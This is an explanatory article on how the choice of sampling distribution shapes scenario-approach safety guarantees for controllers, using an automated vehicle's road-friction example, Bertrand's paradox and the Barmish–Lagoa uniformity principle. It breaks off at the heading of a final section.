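# Choosing the distribution of operating conditions behind a sampling-based safety guarantee

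## What a sampled guarantee says and where the distribution enters

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions, such as an autopilot or the software that brakes and steers an automated vehicle. Whether it works depends partly on conditions it can't control, including road friction, weather, the load on board and the behaviour of people nearby. Engineers can't try every combination of these conditions, so they often draw a limited number at random, usually in a simulator, and test or design the controller on those. They then use a theorem to bound how often the controller will fail on the combinations nobody tried. The bound is a probability, so it requires a probability distribution over the combinations, and in a simulator, an analyst chooses that distribution.

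Control theorists turned to sampling because worst-case bounds, their earlier aim, are so hard to obtain. A worst-case bound is a guarantee for every condition in a set, with no probabilities attached, and it usually requires satisfying infinitely many constraints at once. Tempo and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, calculated how many random samples an engineer needs to estimate, with a stated accuracy and confidence, the probability that a given control system performs acceptably. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, used random samples to design the controller itself, and bounded the share of unsampled constraints that the controller could violate.

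### Conditions, requirements and the violation probability

An operating condition, written δ, is everything about the environment that the controller does not choose and that can change the outcome of a run. For a vehicle, it includes the road's friction and slope, the light, and when the car ahead brakes. The requirement is a yes-or-no test on the run, such as "no collision". The controller and δ together therefore determine whether a run meets the requirement.

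The sampling distribution P is the probability distribution from which the test or design conditions come. The violation probability V_P is the probability, under P, of a condition in which the controller breaks its requirement:

$$V_P = P\{\delta : \text{the controller breaks its requirement under } \delta\}$$

Most of what follows uses a small example with made-up numbers, in which an automated vehicle drives on three kinds of road.

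| Road | Share of conditions under P | Failure rate on that road | Contribution to V_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Wet | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| Icy | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| All | 100% | | 0.409% |

Icy conditions differ in slope, traffic speed and so on, and the vehicle fails in some of them. The 40% is the share of the icy weight that those conditions make up, not the probability of failure in each icy condition. V_P is 0.409%, nearly all of it from ice. The test engineers don't have this table and see only passes and failures.

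### A finished controller that passes every test

Suppose the controller is finished. The engineers draw N conditions independently from P and run the vehicle in each, and it passes all N times. How large could V_P still be?

If the true violation probability is v, one draw gives a pass with probability 1−v, and N independent draws give N passes with probability (1−v)^N. For any v above some level ε, that is less than (1−ε)^N. So choose a small number β, the chance of error that the engineers will tolerate, and set (1−ε)^N = β. Solving for ε gives the zero-failure bound:

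$$V_P \le 1-\beta^{1/N} \quad \text{with confidence } 1-\beta$$

With N = 299 and β = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.997%, so 299 passes out of 299 give a violation probability of at most 1% at 95% confidence. With 298 out of 298, the bound is just above 1%. At this confidence the bound is approximately 3/N, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 passes with no failures. The vehicle in the table would pass all 299 draws about 29% of the time, and the engineers would then correctly report a violation probability of at most 1%.

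The bound needs few tests because it only rules out large values of v, and only when no test has failed. Estimating V_P itself takes far more tests. In *Decision making in an uncertain environment*, Campi and Calafiore use Hoeffding's inequality: the observed share of failures lies within a margin m of the true V_P, with confidence 1−β, once the number of tests reaches ln(2/β)/(2m²). For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, that is 18,445 tests.

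Multiplying the probabilities requires independent tests. Tests from 299 consecutive minutes of one frosty morning are closer to a single draw than to 299 independent draws.

### A controller designed on the samples

Suppose the engineers tuned the brakes on those same 299 conditions until the vehicle passed them all. The clean record would then not be evidence in the sense just used, because the tuning made it certain. Garatti and Campi (2023) describe the general problem in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup*. Optimization favors solutions that violate few of the *sampled* constraints, but the true violation probability of those solutions may not be equally low.

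The scenario approach deals with this. In its mathematics a "scenario" is simply one sampled operating condition. Let the design be a list x of d numbers (the gains of a controller, for instance), with a linear cost cᵀx, and let each condition δ allow only the designs in some set X_δ. The engineer draws N conditions from P and solves

$$\min_x \; c^{T}x \quad \text{subject to } x \in X_{\delta^{(1)}},\ \dots,\ x \in X_{\delta^{(N)}}$$

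The sets have to be convex, which means that any blend of two acceptable designs is acceptable too. Write x*_N for the solution. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that, provided a unique solution exists (they show how to relax this),

$$P^N\{V_P(x^*_N) > \varepsilon\} \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^{i} (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

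The right-hand side is the tail of a binomial distribution, the probability that a coin with probability ε of heads lands heads fewer than d times in N tosses. With one decision variable, the sum has a single term, (1−ε)^N, which is the same as in the zero-failure calculation. Each further variable adds a term, which increases the sum to account for the extra freedom to fit the sample.

Why should d matter, and nothing else about the problem? In a convex problem at most d of the sampled conditions hold the solution in place, in the sense that removing one of them changes the answer. Campi and Garatti first take the problems in which exactly d conditions do so. They take the solution that those d conditions determine and let α be its violation probability. The other N−d draws all agree with that solution with probability (1−α)^(N−d), which is the argument for a finished controller again, inside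 the proof. What remains is how α is distributed, and the surprising answer is that the chance of α being at most a is always a^d, whatever the problem and whatever P. Counting the ways to pick the d conditions then gives

$$P^N\{V_P(x^*_N) > \varepsilon\} = \binom{N}{d}\int_{\varepsilon}^{1} (1-\alpha)^{N-d}\, d\,\alpha^{d-1}\, \mathrm{d}\alpha$$

which equals the binomial tail. So for these problems the theorem is an equality, and for all other convex problems it is an upper bound.

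In practice, an engineer fixes ε and β and solves for N. With ten decision variables and β = 10⁻⁵, bounding the violation probability at 1% takes 2,942 samples, and bounding it at 0.1% takes 29,513. For a finished controller, the 1% bound at the same β takes 1,146 tests without a violation. The earlier bound of Campi and Calafiore required 12,459 samples for 1% and ten variables, even with a looser β of 10⁻⁴.

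One worked example in the 2008 paper, unrelated to control, starts with 1,650 points drawn from an unknown density in the plane and finds the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains them all. Three numbers describe the strip, so d = 3. With confidence of about 1−10⁻⁵, the strip contains at least 99% of the density's probability mass.

Many controllers, including neural networks, don't fit the convex framework. Garatti and Campi dropped the convexity requirement in their 2023 paper. Their bound depends on the number of samples that suffice to reproduce the solution, counted after the optimization and including every sample that the solution violates. Campi and Calafiore also recommend a simpler check after any design, which is to keep the solution and test it on a new batch of sampled conditions. Because the controller is fixed before the new batch is drawn, this test works however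 the controller was designed.

### Two probabilities, ε and β

Either route gives a scenario guarantee that, with confidence 1−β over the draw of the samples, the violation probability is at most ε. The confidence and the violation probability are probabilities of different things, and people often confuse them.

ε is about conditions. It limits the chance that the *next* condition from P is one in which the controller fails. β is about the sample as a whole, all N draws together. Before anyone draws, there is some chance of an unlucky set, one so unrepresentative of P that the resulting controller fails more often than ε. Campi and Calafiore speak of a "bad" multi-sample, and Calafiore and Dabbene (2005), in *Average and Worst-Case Techniques in Convex Optimization with Stochastic Uncertainty*, of scenarios chosen in an "unfortunate" way. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) gives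 the two probability measures separate symbols, which is a good habit. Repeat the whole campaign of drawing and designing many times, and in at most a fraction β of the campaigns will the violation probability come out above ε.

Lowering ε also takes far more additional tests than lowering β. For a finished controller and ε = 1%, the number of clean tests required is 299 at β = 5%, 688 at β = 0.1% and 1,375 at β = one in a million. Dividing ε by ten multiplies the number of tests by ten. The number of tests depends on β only through its logarithm, so authors tend to make β tiny and then disregard it. Garatti and Campi give 10⁻⁷ as typical, and Campi and Calafiore accept 10⁻²⁰.

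A figure such as "confidence 99.99999%" is mathematically sound but can mislead readers of a safety document. They may take it to mean that the vehicle is almost certainly safe, when it means that the sample was almost certainly not a freak sample from P. A smaller β does not correct for a poor choice of P.

### What "distribution-free" means

The derivations above don't assume any particular shape for P. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) states explicitly that P can be any distribution and need not be Gaussian or have a bounded range. Such results are usually called "distribution-free". *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (2026) also uses the term "agnostic", because the user typically doesn't know P.

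The arithmetic connecting N, d, ε and β is the same for every distribution, but the conclusion depends on P, because V_P is defined in terms of P, the same distribution that produced the samples. Similarly, a poll of a thousand Norwegians has about the same margin of error as a poll of a thousand Brazilians, but its results describe only Norway.

Garatti and Campi address a common objection to the claim that the theorem holds for every P. Given any sample, a critic can construct a P that could have generated it and under which the controller fails far more often than ε. They accept that such a P exists, but reply that samples this misleading would be drawn from it with probability at most β. The guarantee therefore covers whichever P generated the sample, but not a different distribution that arises later.

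The theorem also does not use any notion of the samples covering the possible conditions. Garatti and Campi (2019) write in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization* that the set of conditions is just an abstract set with a probability on it, so the idea of a sample "filling it up" is "void of any meaning". In the road example, 299 draws contain no icy road about 5% of the time. The guarantee allows for that because icy roads have a probability of only 1%.

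### Where P comes from: the field or the analyst

Much of this theory developed around recorded data. Garatti and Campi (2019) describe scenarios as a record of past cases, such as earlier demand in an energy market or past temperatures. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) treat each scenario as an observation and P as the chance that a situation occurs. In this setting, P is determined by the process that produced the data, and nobody can write it down, so a theorem that doesn't require knowing P is what one wants. The remaining concerns are whether the draws were independent and whether future conditions will resemble the recorded ones.

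When the samples come from a simulator, the formulas are the same, but the user has to choose the distribution. Campi and Garatti (2007) draw plant parameters according to "some user-chosen probability". *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) includes the same step, although in that field "scenario" means a described traffic situation. The analyst chooses a distribution over the situation's open parameters, and the software samples from it. Usually the analyst starts from the operational design domain, the list of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Domain randomization, which trains a controller in a simulator with randomly redrawn parameters, also requires choosing a distribution.

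In a simulator the analyst knows P exactly, so there is no need for a distribution-free guarantee, which holds even when P is unknown. The analyst doesn't know Q, the distribution of conditions where the system is deployed, and Q does not appear in either the zero-failure bound or the 2008 theorem. The simulated guarantee also depends on the simulator being accurate. If the tyre model is wrong on ice, the passes and failures are wrong before any statistical analysis begins. The rest of the argument assumes a faithful simulator in order to consider the distribution separately.

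The controller itself can shift the distribution. *Performative Scenario Optimization* writes the distribution as P_x, which depends on the decision x. For example, drivers might cut in more often ahead of a car that they know will always brake. Samples collected before drivers changed their behavior would then come from the wrong distribution, even if they came from real roads.

### Two readings of P

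The founders of the approach left open two interpretations of the probability P that an analyst picks. Campi and Calafiore write that P is sometimes the actual probability with which conditions occur, and at other times "simply describes the relative importance we attribute to different uncertainty instances". Nearly the same sentence appears in Campi and Garatti's 2007 paper and again in the 2008 paper with the theorem. The mathematics is the same under either interpretation, but the difference should matter to a reader of the guarantee.

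Under the first interpretation, P is the frequency of operating conditions, so V_P is a forecast. If the 90/9/1 split matches the roads where the vehicle will drive, a violation probability of 0.409% means about 4,090 failures in a million runs, which one can compare with a human driver's record or a legal limit. This interpretation makes the split a factual claim, which somebody has to support with evidence.

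Under the other reading, P is a set of weights. An analyst who worries about ice might give dry roads 40%, wet roads 30% and icy roads 30%. The same vehicle then has a violation probability of 12.03%. Both figures are correct, but the 12.03% is not a prediction of how many vehicles will crash. A bound of "at most 1%" under these weights would mean only that the conditions in which the vehicle fails carry at most 1% of the total weight. Such a bound can still be useful, for instance to compare two controllers under the same weights. Campi and Calafiore consider several decision-makers with different views of the uncertain environment, and look for one decision that keeps the violation probability low under each one's distribution.

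Problems arise when an analyst intends a guarantee under the second reading and the audience understands it under the first. The wording "violation probability at most 1%, confidence 95%" doesn't show which reading the analyst intended. The analyst may have had neither in mind and used whatever ranges and distribution shapes the simulator offered. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu asked which distribution is "reasonable", since the estimated probability depends on that choice, and examined the uniform distribution as a candidate.

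## Why a uniform distribution over parameter ranges is not neutral

An analyst often knows a parameter's range but not how often each value occurs. *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation* (Lagoa and Barmish, 2002) describes a folk theorem among control engineers for this situation: "When in doubt, use the uniform distribution." A uniform distribution treats all values of the chosen variable equally, but it can favor some values when the same physical quantity is expressed another way. Sampling uniformly in that other variable can therefore give the same controller a different violation probability.

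### The friction calculation

Suppose the friction coefficient μ between tyre and road lies between 0.2 (ice) and 1.0 (dry asphalt), and an automated vehicle fails whenever μ is below 0.3. The simulator could take μ as its input, or another quantity that determines μ. On a level road, the stopping distance from a given speed is proportional to 1/μ, and the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop within a given distance is proportional to √μ. An engineer could defend any of these three as the natural quantity to vary.

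| Variable drawn uniformly | Range | Vehicle fails when it is | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.2 to 1.0 | below 0.3 | 12.5% |
| √μ | 0.447 to 1.0 | below 0.548 | 18.2% |
| log μ | −1.609 to 0 | below −1.204 | 25.2% |
| 1/μ | 1 to 5 | above 3.33 | 41.7% |

The vehicle, the roads and the range are the same in every row. The differences come from the change-of-variables formula. If the analyst draws h(μ) uniformly, for some steadily rising or falling function h, the density of μ itself is

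$$p(\mu) = \frac{|h'(\mu)|}{|h(1.0)-h(0.2)|}$$

A uniform distribution over h puts more weight on values of μ where h changes quickly. For h = 1/μ, the density of μ is 1/(4μ²), which is 25 times higher at μ = 0.2 than at μ = 1.0. Integrating this density from μ = 0.2 to μ = 0.3 gives the 41.7%. A suitable choice of h can give any failure probability strictly between 0 and 1.

A uniform distribution stays uniform when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit, or kilograms to pounds, because the slope of h is constant. Conversions for which h is curved are common, and they make the distribution non-uniform. For example, Americans state fuel economy in miles per gallon and Europeans in litres per hundred kilometres, and converting between the two requires taking a reciprocal.

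The discrepancy multiplies when a failure depends on several parameters. If a failure required three independent parameters like this one to be low at the same time, its probability would be about 0.2% if each parameter were uniform and 7.2% if each parameter's reciprocal were uniform. The ends of the range matter too. Lowering the bottom of the friction range from 0.2 to 0.1 as a precaution raises the first figure in the table from 12.5% to 22.2%.

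### Bertrand's chords, and wine and water

Philosophers of probability know this as a problem for the principle of indifference, the rule that alternatives get equal probability when nobody knows a reason to favor one. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if one end of the chord is fixed and its angle is chosen uniformly, and 1/2 if its midpoint is chosen uniformly along a radius. It is 1/4 if the midpoint is chosen uniformly over the circle's area, because the midpoints of the long chords fill an inner circle of half the radius.

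The wine/water paradox is closer to the friction case, since only one quantity is unknown. Edwin Jaynes (1973) gives a version in *The Well-Posed Problem* that he credits to Richard von Mises. The problem is to find the probability that a mixture is at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. If the share of wine is uniform between 1/2 and 1, the answer is 50%. If the ratio of water to wine is uniform between 0 and 1, the answer is 33.3%, because three-quarters wine means a ratio of 1/3. The ratio of wine to water has no uniform distribution, because it runs from 1 to infinity.

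Shackel argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference* that exactly two strategies can resolve Bertrand's paradox. The first is to argue that the question combines several problems and to separate them. The second is to show that it is a single problem with a single answer. To apply the first strategy to a simulator, the analyst must state which variable is uniform and defend that choice. A single answer would be preferable, and statisticians have proposed several ways to get one.

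### Repairs that need more than a list of ranges

Jaynes started from what Bertrand's question leaves out. It doesn't give the circle's size, position or orientation, so if there is a definite answer, turning, enlarging or shifting the circle can't change it. Let f(r) be the density of the chord's midpoint, per unit of area, at distance r from the center of a circle of radius R. Insensitivity to enlargement leaves only the family

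$$f(r) = \frac{q\,r^{\,q-2}}{2\pi R^{q}}$$

with one free constant q. Drawing midpoints uniformly over the area corresponds to q = 2, and drawing them uniformly along a radius to q = 1. The recipe with a uniform angle doesn't fit the family and drops out. Insensitivity to shifts then forces q = 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and 128 successful tosses agreed with the predicted distribution of chord lengths.

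Jaynes writes that having no reason to prefer one event over another does not make the events occur equally often. Straws tossed at a circle follow the distribution predicted by his argument from ignorance because the thrower lacks skill. Any other distribution would give different results if the circle were moved slightly, and a person who can barely hit the circle can't produce such differences consistently. The wine-and-water problem has no thrower, and Jaynes admits that he doesn't see how to apply his method to it. He suggests that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy all the invariances at once.

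Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives each of Bertrand's three answers from the same symmetries of rotation, scale and position by changing only the procedure that selects the chord. He argues that the straw-throwing experiment does not independently confirm Jaynes' analysis, because that analysis is a mathematical description of straw-throwing.

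A line in a simulator's parameter list, such as "friction, 0.2 to 1.0", doesn't specify a procedure for generating values. One could still require that the answer not depend on the scale of the friction coefficient μ, which leads to a uniform distribution in log μ. Its advantage is that friction and stopping distance now give the same probability, 25.2%, because log(1/μ) = −log μ. But on a 10% downhill slope, braking depends on roughly μ − 0.1, and a uniform distribution in log(μ − 0.1) gives 31.5%. It is also unclear why scale should be irrelevant, since a friction coefficient has no units and its value therefore doesn't depend on a choice of units.

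The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that doesn't depend on the variable. It sets the density of a parameter θ proportional to √I(θ), where the Fisher information I(θ) measures how sharply an observation distinguishes θ from nearby values. Two analysts who apply the rule to μ and to 1/μ get the same distribution. What they need is an observation, meaning a measuring process with a known error. For friction the result depends heavily on the instrument:

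- An instrument that measures deceleration, with the same error at every level, gives a density uniform in μ and a failure probability of 12.5%.
- If the error is a fixed percentage of the reading, the density is uniform in log μ and the figure is 25.2%.
- If the instrument measures stopping distance with a constant error, the density is uniform in 1/μ and the figure is 41.7%.

So the old disagreement returns as a disagreement about instruments, and a simulator that reads μ from a configuration file has no instrument.

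Kass and Wasserman, in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, trace how Jeffreys moved from treating a prior (a distribution assigned before seeing data) as the unique representation of ignorance to treating it as chosen by convention. A convention can still be useful because it stops analysts from choosing a prior to get the answer they want. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, recommends confidence in formal rules for choosing priors and more caution about casual versions. A uniform distribution over whatever range the simulator allows looks like one of these casual versions.

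Borrowing any of these rules raises a deeper problem. Statisticians update a prior as observations come in, and with enough good data the starting choice hardly matters. Simulated tests don't update the sampling distribution P. They show whether the vehicle copes with ice, but not how often roads are icy, so P stays as the analyst chose it no matter how many tests are run.

The remaining candidate is maximum entropy, which Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, presented as one step toward removing arbitrariness from priors. The rule selects the density with the largest entropy among all those that agree with the known facts. Entropy, −∫p ln p, measures how spread out a density is. When the only known fact is a range, the rule selects the uniform distribution, which is one reason people regard it as the honest expression of ignorance. But the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on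 the variable used to describe it. Maximizing entropy over densities of μ gives a distribution uniform in μ, while maximizing it over densities of 1/μ gives one uniform in 1/μ. The standard fix is to measure entropy relative to a reference density m. With no further facts, the rule then returns m, which the analyst had to supply.

Maximum entropy becomes useful once there are facts to constrain the distribution. Suppose road records show that the average friction is 0.7. Without that constraint, reference densities uniform in μ, log μ and 1/μ give failure probabilities of 12.5%, 25.2% and 41.7%. Imposing the average changes these to 5.7%, 6.9% and about 8.3%, which removes most of the disagreement.

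### The Barmish–Lagoa defence

The best argument for sampling uniformly is that the uniform distribution is pessimistic, not that it is neutral. Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The Uniform Distribution*, asked which distribution in a class of plausible ones gives the lowest probability that a system meets its requirement. An analyst who samples from that worst distribution gets a figure that holds for every distribution in the class.

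Their class comes from manufacturing. A factory aims for a nominal value, say a 50-microfarad capacitor, and the parts come out between 30 and 70. Write each parameter as a deviation q_i from its nominal value, lying between −r_i and r_i. A joint density belongs to the class if it meets these conditions:

- The deviations q_i are independent of each other.
- Each density is symmetric, so that a part is as likely to be 5 too high as 5 too low.
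- Each density is non-increasing away from zero, so that large deviations are no more likely than small ones.

The class includes truncated bell curves, triangular densities, the uniform density, and the extreme case in which a parameter always equals its nominal value. The analyst does not need to know which of these is the true distribution.

Let the good set be all the deviations with which the system meets its requirement. The Uniformity Principle states that if the good set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and symmetric (if q is in it, so is −q), then

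$$\min_{f \in \text{class}} P_f\{q \in \text{good set}\} = P_{\text{uniform}}\{q \in \text{good set}\}$$

*Worst-case distribution analysis of stochastic programs* (Shapiro, 2004) gives a short proof that the worst-case distribution is uniform. A density that is symmetric about the nominal value and never rises away from it is a weighted average of uniform densities of different widths, all centered on that value. With several independent parameters, these become uniform densities on boxes. The probability of success is then a weighted average of the probabilities for the boxes, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Some uniform distribution on a box is therefore always the worst, though the box may be smaller than the full range. This result is the Truncation Principle, and it holds for a good set of any shape. If the good set is also convex and symmetric, widening the box never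 raises the share of it that is good, so the full range is the worst box.

The result can be much more useful than an estimate from a bell curve chosen because the software offered it. In one of Lagoa and Barmish's examples, a system's stability depends on the roots of a polynomial with twelve uncertain coefficients. A classical worst-case theorem guarantees stability for deviations below 0.021. Lagoa and Barmish allowed deviations of 0.03, over 40% more, and estimated by uniform sampling that the system is stable with probability at least 0.9969 under *every* density in the class.

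When the good set has an awkward shape, the uniform distribution over the full parameter ranges can be badly optimistic. Lagoa and Barmish give the example of a circuit with two uncertain capacitors whose output must never exceed 96.3 volts. Sampling both capacitors uniformly over their ranges gives a probability of 0.691 of meeting this requirement. The worst density in the class gives 0.486. It is uniform on a much smaller box, within 0.17 microfarads of the nominal value for one capacitor and 0.275 for the other. Evidently much of the failure region lies near the nominal values, and sampling over the full ranges gives those failures less weight. Finding the worst box took a search over two widths, and Lagoa and Barmish warn that a grid search becomes infeasible when there are many parameters.

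For an average rather than a probability of success, the largest value can come from holding some of the uncertain parameters fixed. In a ladder of nine resistors, all of which can vary, the average gain is largest when three are held at their nominal values and only the other six are sampled. The average gain is then 0.1864, compared with 0.1554 when all nine vary uniformly.

### The class depends on the variable too

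Lagoa and Barmish open with a damped mass on a spring to show how much the choice of distribution matters. The spring constant k lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and the damping constant between 0.3 and 0.9. They compute the average gain at a very low frequency, where gain is how far the mass moves per unit of force. The average is 2.31 when both constants are uniformly distributed, and 2.00 when both follow bell curves with standard deviation 0.01 near the middle of their ranges.

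At this frequency the gain is almost exactly 1/k. A spring maker could just as well specify 1/k, the compliance, which runs from 1.25 to 5. If the compliance is uniformly distributed over that range, the average gain is about 3.1. But 1/k is a convex function of k, and the uniform distribution gives the largest average of a convex function over the Barmish–Lagoa class. When the class is applied to k, the average gain is therefore at most 2.31 for any density in the class. A uniform distribution of compliance is an equally ordinary assumption about the same spring, yet its average gain is far above that limit.

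All the conditions except independence depend on which variable is used. A density that is symmetric in k is lopsided in 1/k. The nominal value also changes, since the middle of the range is k = 0.5 when the range is expressed in k and k = 0.32 when it is expressed in 1/k.

The friction example shows the same thing for a failure probability. The good values of μ run from 0.3 to 1.0, which isn't symmetric about the middle value of 0.6. But Lagoa and Barmish report an extension of the Uniformity Principle that covers this case. For a single parameter, it requires only that the good values form an unbroken interval containing the nominal one. So 12.5% is the highest failure probability that any density in the class can give. If the class is applied to log μ instead, the highest is 25.2%, and for 1/μ it is 41.7%. All three figures are correct worst cases over "all symmetric densities that fall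 away from the nominal value", and they differ only because the class is applied to a different variable each time.

For manufactured parts, the drawing can usually settle which quantity to use, because it gives a nominal value and a tolerance in a specific quantity. The process errors may also be symmetric in that quantity. Weather has no nominal value around which deviations could be symmetric. Independence is also doubtful, because ice comes with cold, long nights and slower traffic. Shapiro's version suits roads better because it doesn't assume symmetry. Suppose a friction of 0.9 is the most common and values become rarer the further they are from it. The worst-case density is then uniform between 0.2 and 0.9, and the vehicle fails at most 14.3% of the time, which is a fairly informative limit from a weak assumption. Under the same assumption about 1/μ, with the peak at the same road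 surface, the limit is 42.9%.

### What Bai, Tempo and Fu add

Bai and colleagues thought that the requirement of a convex, symmetric good set generally fails in control problems. They also pointed out that the violation probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how much weight P gives the failing conditions, so the figure is meaningless without a reason for choosing P. They then proved two properties of the uniform distribution that hold for good sets of any shape.

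The paper's first theorem compares the weights that another distribution gives to all sets with the same weight as the failing set under some distribution F. In the friction example, sets with a weight of 12.5% when μ is uniform have weights from 2.8% (friction between 0.9 and 1.0) to 41.7% (between 0.2 and 0.3) when 1/μ is uniform. The original 12.5% always lies between the two extremes, and the gap closes only if the other distribution gives every such set the same weight, as F does. F is optimal in this min-max sense, but F can be any continuous distribution. The uniform distribution is optimal only if size was measured by ordinary volume to begin with. The paper acknowledges that the worst-case distribution is "whatever distribution is used to define 'volume'."

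The other theorem concerns the search for the worst performance over the whole range. If an engineer wants to find it to within a given error, and knows only a limit on how fast performance can change with the parameters, the uniform distribution needs the fewest samples. Any other distribution samples some region more sparsely, and the worst condition might be there. This is a decent reason to spread tests evenly when looking for failures, though the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The theorem does not establish how often those failures will occur. The limit on the rate of change also depends on the choice of variable, since performance that changes gently with 1/μ can change abruptly with μ when μ is small.

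### Reporting the bound in more than one variable

Uniform sampling can still be useful, but a report of a bound obtained that way should state which variable was sampled uniformly, and preferably also give the results for other variables that an engineer might have chosen.

Engineers can often bound the violation probability under another distribution without running new tests. Suppose a vehicle passes all 299 tests with μ uniform between 0.2 and 1.0. At 95% confidence, its failing conditions then make up at most 1% of the range, a total width of 0.008. In the worst case, they lie at the bottom of the range, from 0.200 to 0.208. That interval has a probability of 2.4% if log μ is uniform and 4.8% if 1/μ is. The engineers can therefore report a violation probability of at most 1%, 2.4% or 4.8%, depending on which variable is uniform, all at the same 95% confidence. Lowering the 4.8% bound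 to 1% would take 1,485 tests without a failure with μ uniform, or 299 new ones with 1/μ uniform.

The choice of variable doesn't affect the decision if the safety requirement is 5%, but it determines the decision if the requirement is 2%, and somebody then has to justify it. An engineer who can show that the vehicle fails only on slippery roads could instead sample uniformly in 1/μ. This gives slippery roads the most weight of the three distributions, so its bound also holds for the other two. Such a cautious choice resembles the minimax and regret criteria of decision theory.

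An even better approach is to choose the variable for which measurements or physics supply a density. For a capacitor, that is the quantity the factory measures as parts leave the line. For friction, it may be the deceleration that vehicles record when they brake hard. Uniform draws may still be acceptable inside the narrow cells of an operational design domain, because measured frequencies set the weight of each cell and the choice of variable can move weight only within a cell. If 2% of the roads in a representative record have friction below 0.3, the failure probability is 2% whether the simulator's input is μ, log μ or 1/μ, because the change-of-variables formula converts a known density from one variable to another.

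## Which conditions to sample and which to bound in the worst case

Some operating conditions have no measured distribution. For such a condition, an analyst can require the controller to work for every value in a set, without assigning a distribution. The resulting worst-case bound holds under every deployment distribution on that set, including one that produces the worst value every day. But the controller may perform less well in ordinary conditions because it must also handle values that hardly ever occur. For each condition, the analyst can choose whether to sample it or bound its worst case.

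### Deciding condition by condition

A distribution makes sense for a condition when somebody has counted how often its values occur and the counts stay about the same over time. Cargo placement in a delivery van qualifies because the depot can record it every day, but nobody can yet count how other drivers will react to a kind of vehicle that isn't on the road.

It also matters who or what sets a condition's value. Gusts don't get stronger because a controller handles them badly, but a thief who forges satellite positions will look for a forgery that works, so past frequencies are a poor guide to what the thief will try. Operators' choices cause a milder version of this problem. A haulier with permission to carry 20 tonnes may do so on every trip, so a distribution of weights averaged over all hauliers would understate that haulier's risk.

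A worst-case bound is better suited to conditions that could cause severe failures, because it requires neither a large number of tests nor an estimate of how likely extreme conditions are. Showing by sampling, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most one in ten million takes about 30 million tests without a failure. A probability that small also depends on the far tail of the distribution, where there are the fewest records.

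A worst-case bound needs an analysis that somebody can carry out and a requirement that some controller can meet. If the van's stopping distance only grows as friction falls, one run at the lowest friction covers the whole range. A neural network that steers from camera images in changing light rarely allows such a shortcut. No controller can stop a van within 30 metres from motorway speed on ice, so requiring this at every level of friction would rule out every design. The engineers would have to exclude icy roads from the operational design domain, lower the speed, or go back to sampling friction from a distribution.

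For an automated delivery van, the choices might look like this:

| Condition | Known frequencies | Who or what sets it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement of cargo | Depot records | Chance | Sample |
| Road friction | Road records, by season | Weather | Sample, above a lower limit |
| Crosswind direction on a new route | None yet | Weather | Worst case |
| Total weight | Differ by customer | Operator | Worst case, up to the legal limit |
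| Forged satellite positions | None | Opponent | Worst case, among forgeries the receiver would accept |

### Two meanings of "at most 1%, whatever the wind"

Write δ for the sampled conditions and w for the conditions that get a worst-case treatment, with W the set of values that w can take. A mixed guarantee can then take two forms. The per-value guarantee is

$$\max_{w \in W} \; P\{\delta : \text{the controller fails under } (\delta, w)\} \le \varepsilon$$

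and the joint guarantee is

$$P\{\delta : \text{the controller fails under } (\delta, w) \text{ for some } w \in W\} \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose a crosswind from the left tips the van over when its load sits too far to the right, as 1% of loads do, and a crosswind from the right tips it over when its load sits too far to the left, as another 1% do. The failure probability is 1% for each wind direction, so the van has a per-value guarantee of 1%. But 2% of loads fail in one wind or the other, so the joint guarantee is 2%. A joint guarantee at any level implies a per-value guarantee at the same level, because the loads that fail in one particular wind are among those that fail in at least one wind.

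The two guarantees differ in the order of their quantifiers. The per-value guarantee fixes the wind and then draws the load, while the joint guarantee draws the load and then takes the worst wind for that load. If wind and load are independent, the van's true failure rate is 1%, the average of the 1% rates for each wind, and the per-value guarantee is enough. If they are related, for example because morning deliveries tend to sit on the right and morning winds tend to come from the left, the rate can be anything up to 2%. An opponent who can see the load before choosing the wind can raise the rate to 2%.

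The gap can be much wider than this. Suppose a trailer sways out of control when the frequency of gusts is close to its natural frequency, which depends on the load. For any one gust frequency, perhaps 1% of loads make the trailer sway out of control. But every load has some gust frequency at which this happens, so the joint failure probability is 100%.

When W is a short list, the joint guarantee takes no extra testing. For a per-value guarantee of 1% at 95% confidence, the engineers run 299 loads in each of the two winds, 598 runs in all, and every run has to pass. If they use the same 299 loads in both winds, the 598 passes also establish the joint guarantee. A simulator can repeat a load exactly, so there is little reason to settle for the weaker per-value guarantee.

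The scenario theorem for convex designs also applies here. For each sampled load, the allowed designs are now those that work in every wind, and they form a convex set because an intersection of convex sets is convex. With ten decision variables and β = 10⁻⁵, the usual 2,942 samples therefore bound the joint failure probability at 1%. The optimization is harder because the design must meet the requirement for every w in W at each sampled load.

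### Random draws rarely hit the worst case

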